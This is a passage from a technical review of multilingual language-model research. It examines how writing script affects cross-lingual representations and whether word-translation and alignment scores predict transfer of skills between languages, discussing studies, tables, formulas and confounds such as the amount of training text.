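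Words can also split into many tokens because their language has little training text, since tokenizers mostly give whole-word tokens to languages with a lot of it. Estonian uses the Latin alphabet, yet Llama 2 split nearly all of Wendler and colleagues' Estonian test words. A low English-Hindi score can therefore reflect the script, the number of tokens, the amount of Hindi training text or a lack of shared meaning. Reporting scores separately for words of one, two and more tokens helps a little, but isolating the effect of script requires a language written in two scripts.

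### One language in two scripts

Serbian speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and fixed rules convert one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same. The study covers five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

The test material was 30 sentence triplets, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. To compare two sentences, Karne used sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands, 65,536 in this case. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property of the text. The overlap between two sentences with feature sets A and B is:

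J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, if each sentence activates 50 features and 37 of them are the same, the overlap is 37/63, or about 0.59. These were the averages:

| Comparison | Smallest model | Largest model | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
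| Unrelated sentences, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The same sentence written in two scripts shared far more active features than unrelated sentences did, and the gap grew from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.44 in the largest. Karne emphasises that changing the script affected the features less than paraphrasing did. This is true on average, but in the smallest model changing the script had the larger effect.

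The study uses only the hidden state of each sentence's final token. Karne says that the two scripts share no tokens, but doesn't say whether the sentences end in a full stop, which would be the same token in both. If they do, the compared hidden states start from identical embeddings. This could account for part of the 0.28, but not for the main result, because unrelated sentences would share the full stop too and their overlap was much lower. The study would also be comparing summaries of whole sentences at a punctuation mark, which is different from comparing two words.

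The study also provides little evidence about words split into many tokens, because the Latin and Cyrillic versions differed by only one or two tokens on average. That difference had no meaningful correlation with feature overlap (0.055). The experiment therefore suggests that a model can connect two scripts without shared letters, at least when it splits both into similar numbers of tokens and has seen plenty of text in each.

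*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) supports the main result in a larger study, using 300 professionally translated sentences and every layer of the largest Gemma 3 model. The overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 for English paraphrases, and 0.50 for Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, both in Cyrillic. The autoencoders were configured differently, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The study also uses the last token. Averaging over all tokens gave the same order but separated related from unrelated sentences less clearly.

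Script still had some effect. Karne selected features whose labels described a meaning and that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features were inactive for the Serbian version up to four times as often as for a reworded English one. They were also inactive for the Cyrillic version of the Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as for the Latin version, although the two contain exactly the same words.

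Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They romanized text from languages such as Hindi, rewriting it in Latin letters, and compared the "language-associated" units that the original and romanized versions activated in Llama and Gemma models. The overlap was typically below 0.3. Even romanized Hindi with and without accent marks activated largely different units.

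The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the model. Verma and colleagues selected units that are active mainly for one language, while Karne counted all active features. If a hidden state has a concept part and a language part, Verma and colleagues measured mostly the language part, which script evidently affects strongly. Their romanized text is also less natural than Serbian in either alphabet, since software produced it and the models had probably seen little text like it.

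*The Latin Substrate* gives more direct evidence that script and content are partly separable. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish native from romanized text in the early layers, but did so almost perfectly in later ones. The researchers calculated the difference between the average hidden states for the two scripts. Adding this difference to the hidden states while the model was writing switched the script of the answer and largely preserved its content. The difference vector for switching to Latin script, calculated from Hindi and Arabic, also worked for Greek, Thai and Cyrillic text. A nearest-neighbour test of word translation in a late layer may therefore give two words a lower similarity score because their scripts differ, even if the model represents their meanings alike.

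### Romanized words inside the model

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens, which converts intermediate hidden states into tokens, to models writing single words in languages with non-Latin scripts. When Llama 2 7B translated French "porte" (door) into Hindi "दरवाज़ा" (darwaza), the lens sometimes showed Latin-script pieces such as "w" and "aza" in layers 20 to 29 before the Devanagari characters appeared.

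They found these romanized pieces for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. The criterion was fairly loose: a piece counted if its probability exceeded 0.1, even if it was a single letter from the romanized word. In Gemma 2 9B, pieces met this criterion in at most about 1% of cases when the model was writing the first token of a word, and in up to 20% when it was writing the last. They are therefore common only once the model has largely settled on a word. The model may romanize some words before producing the native script, but these readings don't establish that this step is necessary.

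The patching experiment in the same study is stronger evidence about meaning. Saji and colleagues took the hidden state of a Hindi word from a Hindi-Italian translation prompt and inserted it into a Malayalam-Italian prompt, once with the Hindi word in Devanagari and once with it in Latin letters. The probability of the right Italian word varied with the layer of the swap in almost exactly the same way for both scripts. The KL divergence between the two curves was below 0.01, where 0 means identical. Averaging over several Indian languages gave the same result.

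Gemma 2 9B could therefore use a word's meaning about equally well from either script. This result is limited to simple words, answers in Italian, and a model that knows Hindi well. Even when a model easily understands a word in its native script, writing the word in that script seems to take extra processing if the script is non-Latin. When the model translated from French into Tamil or Malayalam, the romanized form of the answer appeared one or two layers earlier than the native form.

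### What a transliteration test can show

A tester can look for an effect of script by transliterating the test words, that is, rewriting them letter by letter in another script, and scoring them again. If the score rises, it is tempting to conclude that the model shared the meaning all along and the script had hidden it. But transliteration also makes cognates look alike. Three Russian words with English translations illustrate the problem:

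| Russian | In Latin letters | Meaning | Effect of relying on spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| культура | kultura | culture | Right answer |
| собака | sobaka | dog | No help |
| магазин | magazin | shop | Wrong answer, "magazine" |

A gain on "kultura" could come from spelling alone, but a gain on words like "sobaka", which don't resemble their English translations, suggests that the Latin form gives the model easier access to the meaning, perhaps because its tokens are more familiar. If errors like "magazine" also become more frequent, at least part of the overall gain comes from spelling.

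Transliteration changes both the letters and the tokens, so even if a model does better on "sobaka" than on the Cyrillic spelling, a tester can't tell which change helped. The tester could compare words that have the same number of tokens before and after transliteration, though one token may still be much more common in the training data than another.

If the score doesn't rise, script may still be a barrier. Romanized Russian is much rarer than Russian in Cyrillic, so the model may have lost as much from the unfamiliar form as it gained from the Latin letters. Romanization can also remove information, as when Chinese "妈" (mother) and "马" (horse) both become "ma" without tone marks. Serbian avoids both problems, so an English-Serbian lexicon scored in both alphabets would be a better control. The Latin version can still create false friends. Serbian "пас" (dog) becomes "pas", which means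 "not" in French.

Programs can also learn how the letters of two scripts correspond. Riley and Gildea (2020), in *Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction Across Writing Systems*, added this kind of spelling information to a program that matches word vectors, and tested it on English-Russian, Polish-Russian and Hindi-Bengali. This is useful for building a dictionary, but any resulting rise in the score comes from the spelling information and doesn't show that the word vectors are closer in meaning.

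Adding transliterated text to a model's training is a different experiment, because it can change the model's representations. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) reports that it improved alignment, with the transliterated form acting as an intermediary between translations. The improvement was especially strong when training also rewarded the model for distinguishing matching pairs from random ones. However, better alignment did not consistently improve results on other tasks, so a higher alignment score after such training is not enough to show that skills will carry over better.

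### Whether a shared script helps transfer

Several studies find that cross-lingual transfer works better between languages with the same script. In the largest, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much training on one language helps with another for every combination of 38 languages. They first trained a model on d tokens of the target language. Then they measured how many tokens, n, a model trained on equal parts of two languages needed to predict the target language equally well:

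transfer score = (2d − n) / d

A score of 0 means the two-language model needed as much target text as the other model, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. The average was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different ones. So a second language usually hurt, but less if it shared the script. Sharing a language family also helped, but not as much as sharing a script. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Languages with the same script may also be alike in other ways.

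A small experiment supports the idea that visible differences between languages make it harder for models to transfer knowledge between them. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 2 million parameters on invented facts about people, such as their city of birth, in two artificial languages. Each character was a separate token, so writing one language in capitals and the other in lowercase gave them different tokens. The models transferred facts between the languages better when both were in lowercase than when one was in capitals.

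Blum and colleagues attribute this to how easily the model can tell which language it is reading. If a script makes that obvious, the model may separate the languages early in training, before it has learned the facts. Their artificial languages are much simpler than real ones, but the explanation fits the experiments with renumbered vocabularies, where models that write text transferred almost nothing without shared tokens. Blum and colleagues also found that four ordinary language models answered factual questions more consistently with their English answers in languages that shared more vocabulary with English, with an average correlation of 0.69.

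Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found no added effect of script. They further trained seven existing models on 4,800 reading comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, then tested them on 100 questions each in Hebrew, Amharic, Maltese, Japanese, Korean and French. The gains depended mostly on how badly a model had done before this training. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 41% to 85% in Hebrew, but also from 58% to 91% in French.

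The Arabic training seems mainly to have taught the models how to give their answers. The two models that gained most, GPT-OSS-120B and its smaller version, improved about as much without it when they reasoned before answering. To test for an effect of script, Haj Ahmed and colleagues compared Hebrew with the other languages, because the Hebrew and Arabic scripts both represent mainly consonants. After accounting for earlier accuracy, Hebrew gained 4.85 percentage points more (standard error 4.16), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to about 13 points.

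This is a weak test of shared script, because Hebrew and Arabic have no letters in common. None of the six languages could share word tokens with Arabic. Persian or Urdu, which use versions of the Arabic alphabet, would have been a better choice.

The disagreement also has to do with what is transferred. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models on three tasks. They asked each question ten times per language and estimated what percentage of a model's accuracy in the source language it kept in other languages:

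| Task | Same script | Different script |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language | 79.1% | 61.7% |
| School mathematics | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions that require concepts and reasoning | 79.0% | 80.9% |

Script made a clear difference only on factual questions. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that these questions require the model to match names of people and places across languages, which is harder when the names look different. Mathematics and reasoning depend less on individual names. The Arabic study's result fits this pattern because it tested reading comprehension, where the passage contains the necessary facts. Word translation also requires a model to match particular words, so a low score between two scripts may be a better sign that facts will fail to transfer than that reasoning skills will.

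### Tokens that correspond without being identical

Counting identical tokens is a poor way to predict transfer between scripts. One common measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often each token occurs in the two languages. If P and Q are the two frequency distributions and M is their average, it is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

When two languages share no tokens, each token's frequency in M is half its frequency in the language it comes from. Both KL terms are then exactly 1 bit, so the JSD is also 1 bit for any such pair. Hindi and Urdu are closely related and transfer well to each other, but their JSD is almost as high as that of two unrelated languages with different scripts.

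In *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025) propose measuring "token alignability" instead. They split sentences and their translations into tokens, then run eflomal, a program that learns which tokens in the two languages tend to correspond. If the token for "dog" regularly appears in sentences whose translations contain the token for "собака", the two are easy to align, although they look nothing alike. A single byte that occurs in thousands of Hindi words has no regular counterpart. Alignability therefore measures both how well two languages correspond and how sensibly the tokenizer splits them.

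They tested whether this predicts transfer in small multilingual encoders. For language pairs with different scripts, these were the strengths of the rank correlations with transfer, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

| Task | Shared tokens (JSD) | Token alignability |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Analysing sentence structure | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Finding names | 0.30 | 0.52 |
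| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Alignability predicted transfer better than shared tokens did on the three tasks that label individual words. With a different tokenizer, however, the two measures did about equally well for names (0.49 and 0.48). For languages with the same script, shared tokens were the better predictor on three of the four tasks in the table. The amount of text in the target language also correlated with transfer from English, at 0.80 to 0.87 for XNLI and 0.26 to 0.54 for the other tasks.

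Alignability also predicted how well the encoders matched translated sentences. For languages in different scripts, its correlation with matching was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for shared tokens, but Hämmerl and colleagues had computed both measures on the sentences being matched. On a separate collection, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.19. Among models that write text, alignability was the better predictor overall for Mistral 7B, but shared tokens were better for Aya 23 and Llama 3. Those two models may rely more on identical tokens, as the models in Kallini and colleagues' experiments did.

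Hämmerl and colleagues did not test word translation, and their score describes a whole body of text. The score could help a tester anticipate which language pairs the tokenizer will put at a disadvantage, but it can't identify which words in a lexicon will be affected.

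## Does the score predict transfer between languages?

Most researchers care how well a model matches 1,500 words because they expect the score to predict something else, such as whether a model that learned a task in English can also do it in Turkish. If the score doesn't predict such transfer, the test may still help with building dictionaries, but it can't explain why some skills carry over and others don't.

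A score that identifies the better of two programs for English-Turkish may still fail to predict whether a given program will work better for Turkish or for French.

### Word vectors tuned to the dictionary

Glavaš and colleagues tested whether programs that map word vectors well are also good for other purposes. They aligned vectors from Wikipedia and used them in three tasks besides word translation:

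- XNLI, where a network learns from English sentence pairs and then receives German, French, Russian or Turkish ones
- recognising the topics of TED talks in five languages after training on English
- searching for documents in one language with a query in another, by comparing averaged word vectors

These are the average scores of three programs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the right labels that a program finds with the share of its labels that are right.

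| Program | Word translation (MAP) | XNLI (accuracy) | Topics (F1) | Document search (MAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCSLS, 5,000 word pairs | 0.437 | 38.5% | 0.510 | 0.162 |
| Procrustes, 5,000 word pairs | 0.405 | 57.4% | 0.267 | 0.196 |
| VecMap, no word pairs | 0.375 | 58.1% | 0.405 | 0.155 |

RCSLS was the best program at word translation, but on XNLI it scored little better than the 33% expected from guessing. It adjusts its mapping to maximise CSLS, the hub-corrected similarity, between the two words in each pair of its training dictionary, which is almost exactly what the word translation test measures. Unlike the other programs, it also lets the mapping stretch the space.

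Glavaš and colleagues suspect that the resulting distortions harm transfer, but they leave the exact cause open. One possible cause is the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a mapping could distort it badly without lowering the word translation score. A network trained on English vectors would then receive vectors unlike those in its training data. But this doesn't explain why RCSLS was the best at recognising topics.

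Across all the programs, word translation had a correlation of 0.27 with XNLI, 0.39 with topic classification and 0.76 with document search. Without RCSLS, the correlations were 0.95, 0.27 and 0.91. The 0.95 probably overstates how well word translation predicts XNLI results, because some programs had failed at word translation altogether. One failed on all four XNLI language pairs and got only 38.6% on XNLI. The programs that worked on all four pairs had similar XNLI scores, between 53.6% and 58.1%. The word translation score can therefore identify a broken mapping, but it is less clear that it can rank the good ones.

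Across individual language pairs, the correlation between word translation scores and XNLI scores was only 0.13. Word translation worked much better for English-French than for English-Turkish, yet the Procrustes mapping scored lower on XNLI in French (53.4%) than in Turkish (56.8%). XNLI covers only four of the pairs, and Glavaš and colleagues note that the way its test sentences were translated may have affected the scores.

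### Words and grammar in recurrent networks

A model might share its vocabulary between languages without sharing grammar. Dhar and Bisazza examined this with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They scored word translation, and also trained a classifier to recognise parts of speech from the hidden states of French words and tested it on Italian words.

Some changes in training lowered the word translation score but improved transfer between languages. Networks trained on nine languages were worse at word translation than networks trained on two, but better at transferring parts of speech from French to Italian. Training a network to translate into English, instead of to predict the next word, slightly lowered its word translation score. But the classifier lost only 27.7 percentage points when it learned from French instead of Italian, compared with 37.2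 with next-word training.

Changes in training that improved word translation did not improve grammatical transfer. A comparison across language pairs would still make word translation look like a good predictor of it, because word translation and part-of-speech transfer were both far worse between French and German than between French and Italian, which are more closely related.

Dhar and Bisazza also tested whether training on French text helps a network choose the right Italian verb form, as in "The boys, who were lost in the forest, were found". A network trained only on a small amount of Italian was right 79.8% of the time. A network trained first on French, with no shared vocabulary, reached 83.2%, even though its French and Italian words were hardly aligned. On grammatical nonsense sentences, the French training lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 76.8%, so the network may have gained something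 other than grammar.

### Encoders

Results for BERT-style encoders look more favourable. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) trained encoders on a language and an altered copy of it, in which every token matched one in the original. The alignment between matching tokens' embeddings had a rank correlation with transfer of 0.94 on XNLI, 0.93 on named-entity recognition and 0.89 on part-of-speech tagging. This is the strongest evidence for a word-level measure, but real languages don't correspond token by token.

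*First Align, then Predict* (2021) studied real languages in multilingual BERT. The similarity between the model's representations of a sentence and its translation correlated with how much accuracy the model lost in another language. The correlation was 0.76 for sentence structure, 0.75 for parts of speech and 0.47 for names.

*Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* compared four encoders in five languages and found that strong alignment correlated better with transfer than weak alignment did. An ordinary word translation test measures weak alignment, because it searches only words of the target language.

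### Sentence matching in large language models

Recent studies of large language models have mostly tested sentences rather than words. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens and searched for its translation among 997 sentences, covering all 1,190 ordered pairs of 35 languages. With both Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the search found the right sentence less than half the time on average. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and languages with little training text scored less than half the overall average.

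They then trained the models in five widely spoken languages to label parts of voice assistant requests, such as a time or a place, and tested them in 25 other languages. In both models, languages with better sentence matching in the middle layers also had better transfer (p < 0.01).

To find out whether better alignment improves transfer, Liu and Niehues added training that pulled translated sentences together in a middle layer. They used English and the five languages with the weakest transfer in an earlier model, including Welsh and Swahili. The table shows sentence matching across all 20 languages in this experiment, and the average F1 (out of 100) in the 15 that had no labelled examples:

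| Model | Sentence matching before | Sentence matching after | Transfer before | Transfer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 39.4% | 73.2% | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 20.9% | 20.5% | 53.5 | 55.3 |

For both models, the size of the change in the matching score was a poor guide to the change in transfer. Llama's matching score nearly doubled, but its transfer rose by only 1.5 points. Qwen's transfer improved slightly more with no gain in matching. Sentences in Qwen may have moved closer to their translations without becoming the nearest match, a change this kind of score can't detect.

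### Questions that transfer and questions that don't

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared individual multiple-choice questions within each language. It divided the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English by whether the model also answered the translated version correctly.

One of their alignment measures uses questions with two possible endings, such as "I am a cat" followed by "Meow!" or "Woof!". A question counts as aligned if each English combination of beginning and ending is closer to its French translation than to the French version with the other ending.

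They used three such measures on eleven combinations of language and test. In 30 of these 33 comparisons, the questions that transferred were better aligned than those that didn't, and the difference was statistically significant in 8. The measures overlap and use the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than 33 separate experiments would be. Difficult wording could also make a question harder to match and harder to answer.

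Activation patching provided a more direct test. Llama had answered 148 reading questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian. Ravisankar and colleagues copied a hidden state from near the end of the English prompt into the Italian prompt. Doing this at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers.

Some of those corrections could occur because the hidden state contains the right answer letter. To control for this, the researchers used an unrelated English question with the same answer letter. For 41.2% of the Italian questions, only the matching English question corrected the answer. The model could evidently use information from the English question that it had failed to construct from the Italian one. But this hidden state reflects the whole passage and the question, so the result doesn't show that individual Italian words were poorly aligned.

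### Which language to use for examples

A model can also transfer a skill between languages from examples in its prompt, without further training. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, gave six models four solved examples in one language and a question in another. The study covers seven tasks and 18 languages. The models come from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, and none is larger than about 4 billion parameters.

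Examples in the same language as the question worked best in only about 24% of cases. Philippy and colleagues measured alignment by comparing the layouts of translated sentences in each model's last layer. Alignment predicted performance much better than the linguistic similarity of the two languages did, although the strength of the correlation varied between tasks and models.

They also report that languages in which models answer well tend to be poor languages for examples, with a correlation of −0.932. This may largely be an artefact. A language's score as a source leaves out questions in that language. If the language of the examples made no difference, and models scored r for questions in language L, then L's average as a source would be:

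source score of L = (sum of all n languages' scores − r) / (n − 1)

This falls as r rises, so the correlation would be exactly −1. English gets a low source score because its average leaves out the questions in English, which are the easiest.

### Whether alignment with English is enough

*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways of scoring alignment in 44 languages, using two versions each of Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B. One score is based on tokens, and the other 26 measure sentences or longer texts.

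With each model's best score out of 27, alignment with English correlated at 0.70 to 0.97 with accuracy on reading questions. The best score was chosen after seeing the results, so these correlations are higher than a score chosen in advance would give. The alignment scores and the reading questions also use the same kind of text.

For translation between any two languages, it seems natural to measure how well those two are aligned with each other. But the source language's alignment with English was the better predictor in five of the six models:

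| Model | Source language with English | Source with target language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, base | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3, base | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3, base | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Ministral 3, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.43 |

When Al Ali and colleagues also included the target language's alignment with English, direct alignment between the two languages added almost nothing to the prediction. The exception was seven closely related language pairs, where the best prediction put 84% to 88% of the weight on direct alignment.

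The main result has been interpreted as evidence that models translate through English. Another explanation is that alignment with English mostly measures how well a model knows a language. In Qwen3, languages that aligned well with English usually aligned well with other languages too, with correlations often above 0.9.

### Training text as a common cause

A model is usually better at a language if it was trained on more text in that language. In *ChiKhaPo*, word translation scores rose with the number of Wikipedia documents in a language. *M-GATE* (2026), which had models translate the same sentences into every language, found that translation quality also depended heavily on how well a language was represented in training. More text can therefore raise both the alignment score and the task score, making them correlate even if neither affects the other.

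The following invented example has eight languages, four with 1 billion tokens of training text and four with 100 billion:

| Language | Training tokens | Word translation | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 20% | 40% |
| B | 1 billion | 20% | 50% |
| C | 1 billion | 30% | 40% |
| D | 1 billion | 30% | 50% |
| E | 100 billion | 70% | 70% |
| F | 100 billion | 70% | 80% |
| G | 100 billion | 80% | 70% |
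| H | 100 billion | 80% | 80% |

Across all eight languages, word translation scores and transfer have a correlation of 0.93. Among languages with the same amount of text, the correlation is zero. Languages C and D have higher word translation scores than A and B, but average transfer is 45% for both pairs.

With real data, a researcher can adjust for the amount of text by calculating a partial correlation. If r(w,t) is the correlation between word translation and transfer, and d is the amount of text, it is:

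r(w,t given d) = (r(w,t) − r(w,d) × r(t,d)) / √((1 − r(w,d)²)(1 − r(t,d)²))

In the example, the top of the fraction is 0.930 − 0.981 × 0.949, which is zero apart from rounding.

A result of zero would not prove that alignment is irrelevant, because the small differences within each group could come from gaps in the lexicons, which would hide a real effect. The amount of text isn't a perfect measure either. *M-GATE* found that models translated Maltese better than its presence on the web would suggest, perhaps because it is an official EU language with many professional translations. *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (2025) found no consistent link between the performance of XGLM, a multilingual model, and the amount of text in a language.

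The studies differ in whether they kept the amount of text constant:

| Study | Unit | What varied | Same amount of text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glavaš and colleagues | Words | Mapping programs | Yes |
| Glavaš and colleagues | Words | Language pairs | No |
| Dhar and Bisazza, parts of speech | Words | Training task and language pair | Yes, approximately |
| Liu and Niehues, correlation | Sentences | Languages | No |
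| Liu and Niehues, added training | Sentences | One model before and after | Yes, apart from the added sentences |
| Ravisankar and colleagues | Whole questions | Questions within a language | Yes |
| Philippy and colleagues | Sentences | Language pairs | No |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Sentences | Languages | No |

Philippy and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of text separately, but did not adjust the correlation between alignment and transfer for it. Related languages and shared scripts can also raise both scores, so matching languages by amount of text removes only one common cause.

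The large language model studies that kept the text constant support a modest link between alignment and transfer. Ravisankar and colleagues found mostly small differences between questions, and Liu and Niehues gained only a few points from a large improvement in matching. The high correlations across languages therefore probably overstate how much alignment contributes to transfer. Renumbering tokens while keeping the text constant had much larger effects on transfer, but it changed the vocabulary as well as the alignment.

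None of these four studies of large language models scored single words against a bilingual lexicon. Sentence scores can't replace that test, because a sentence can match its translation through a few distinctive words even if the model represents the rest poorly. In Shao and colleagues' models, for instance, training without mixed-language documents hurt word matching much more than sentence matching. A word score might therefore predict transfer better than a sentence score on tasks that depend on details, but worse on tasks that need only the general meaning.
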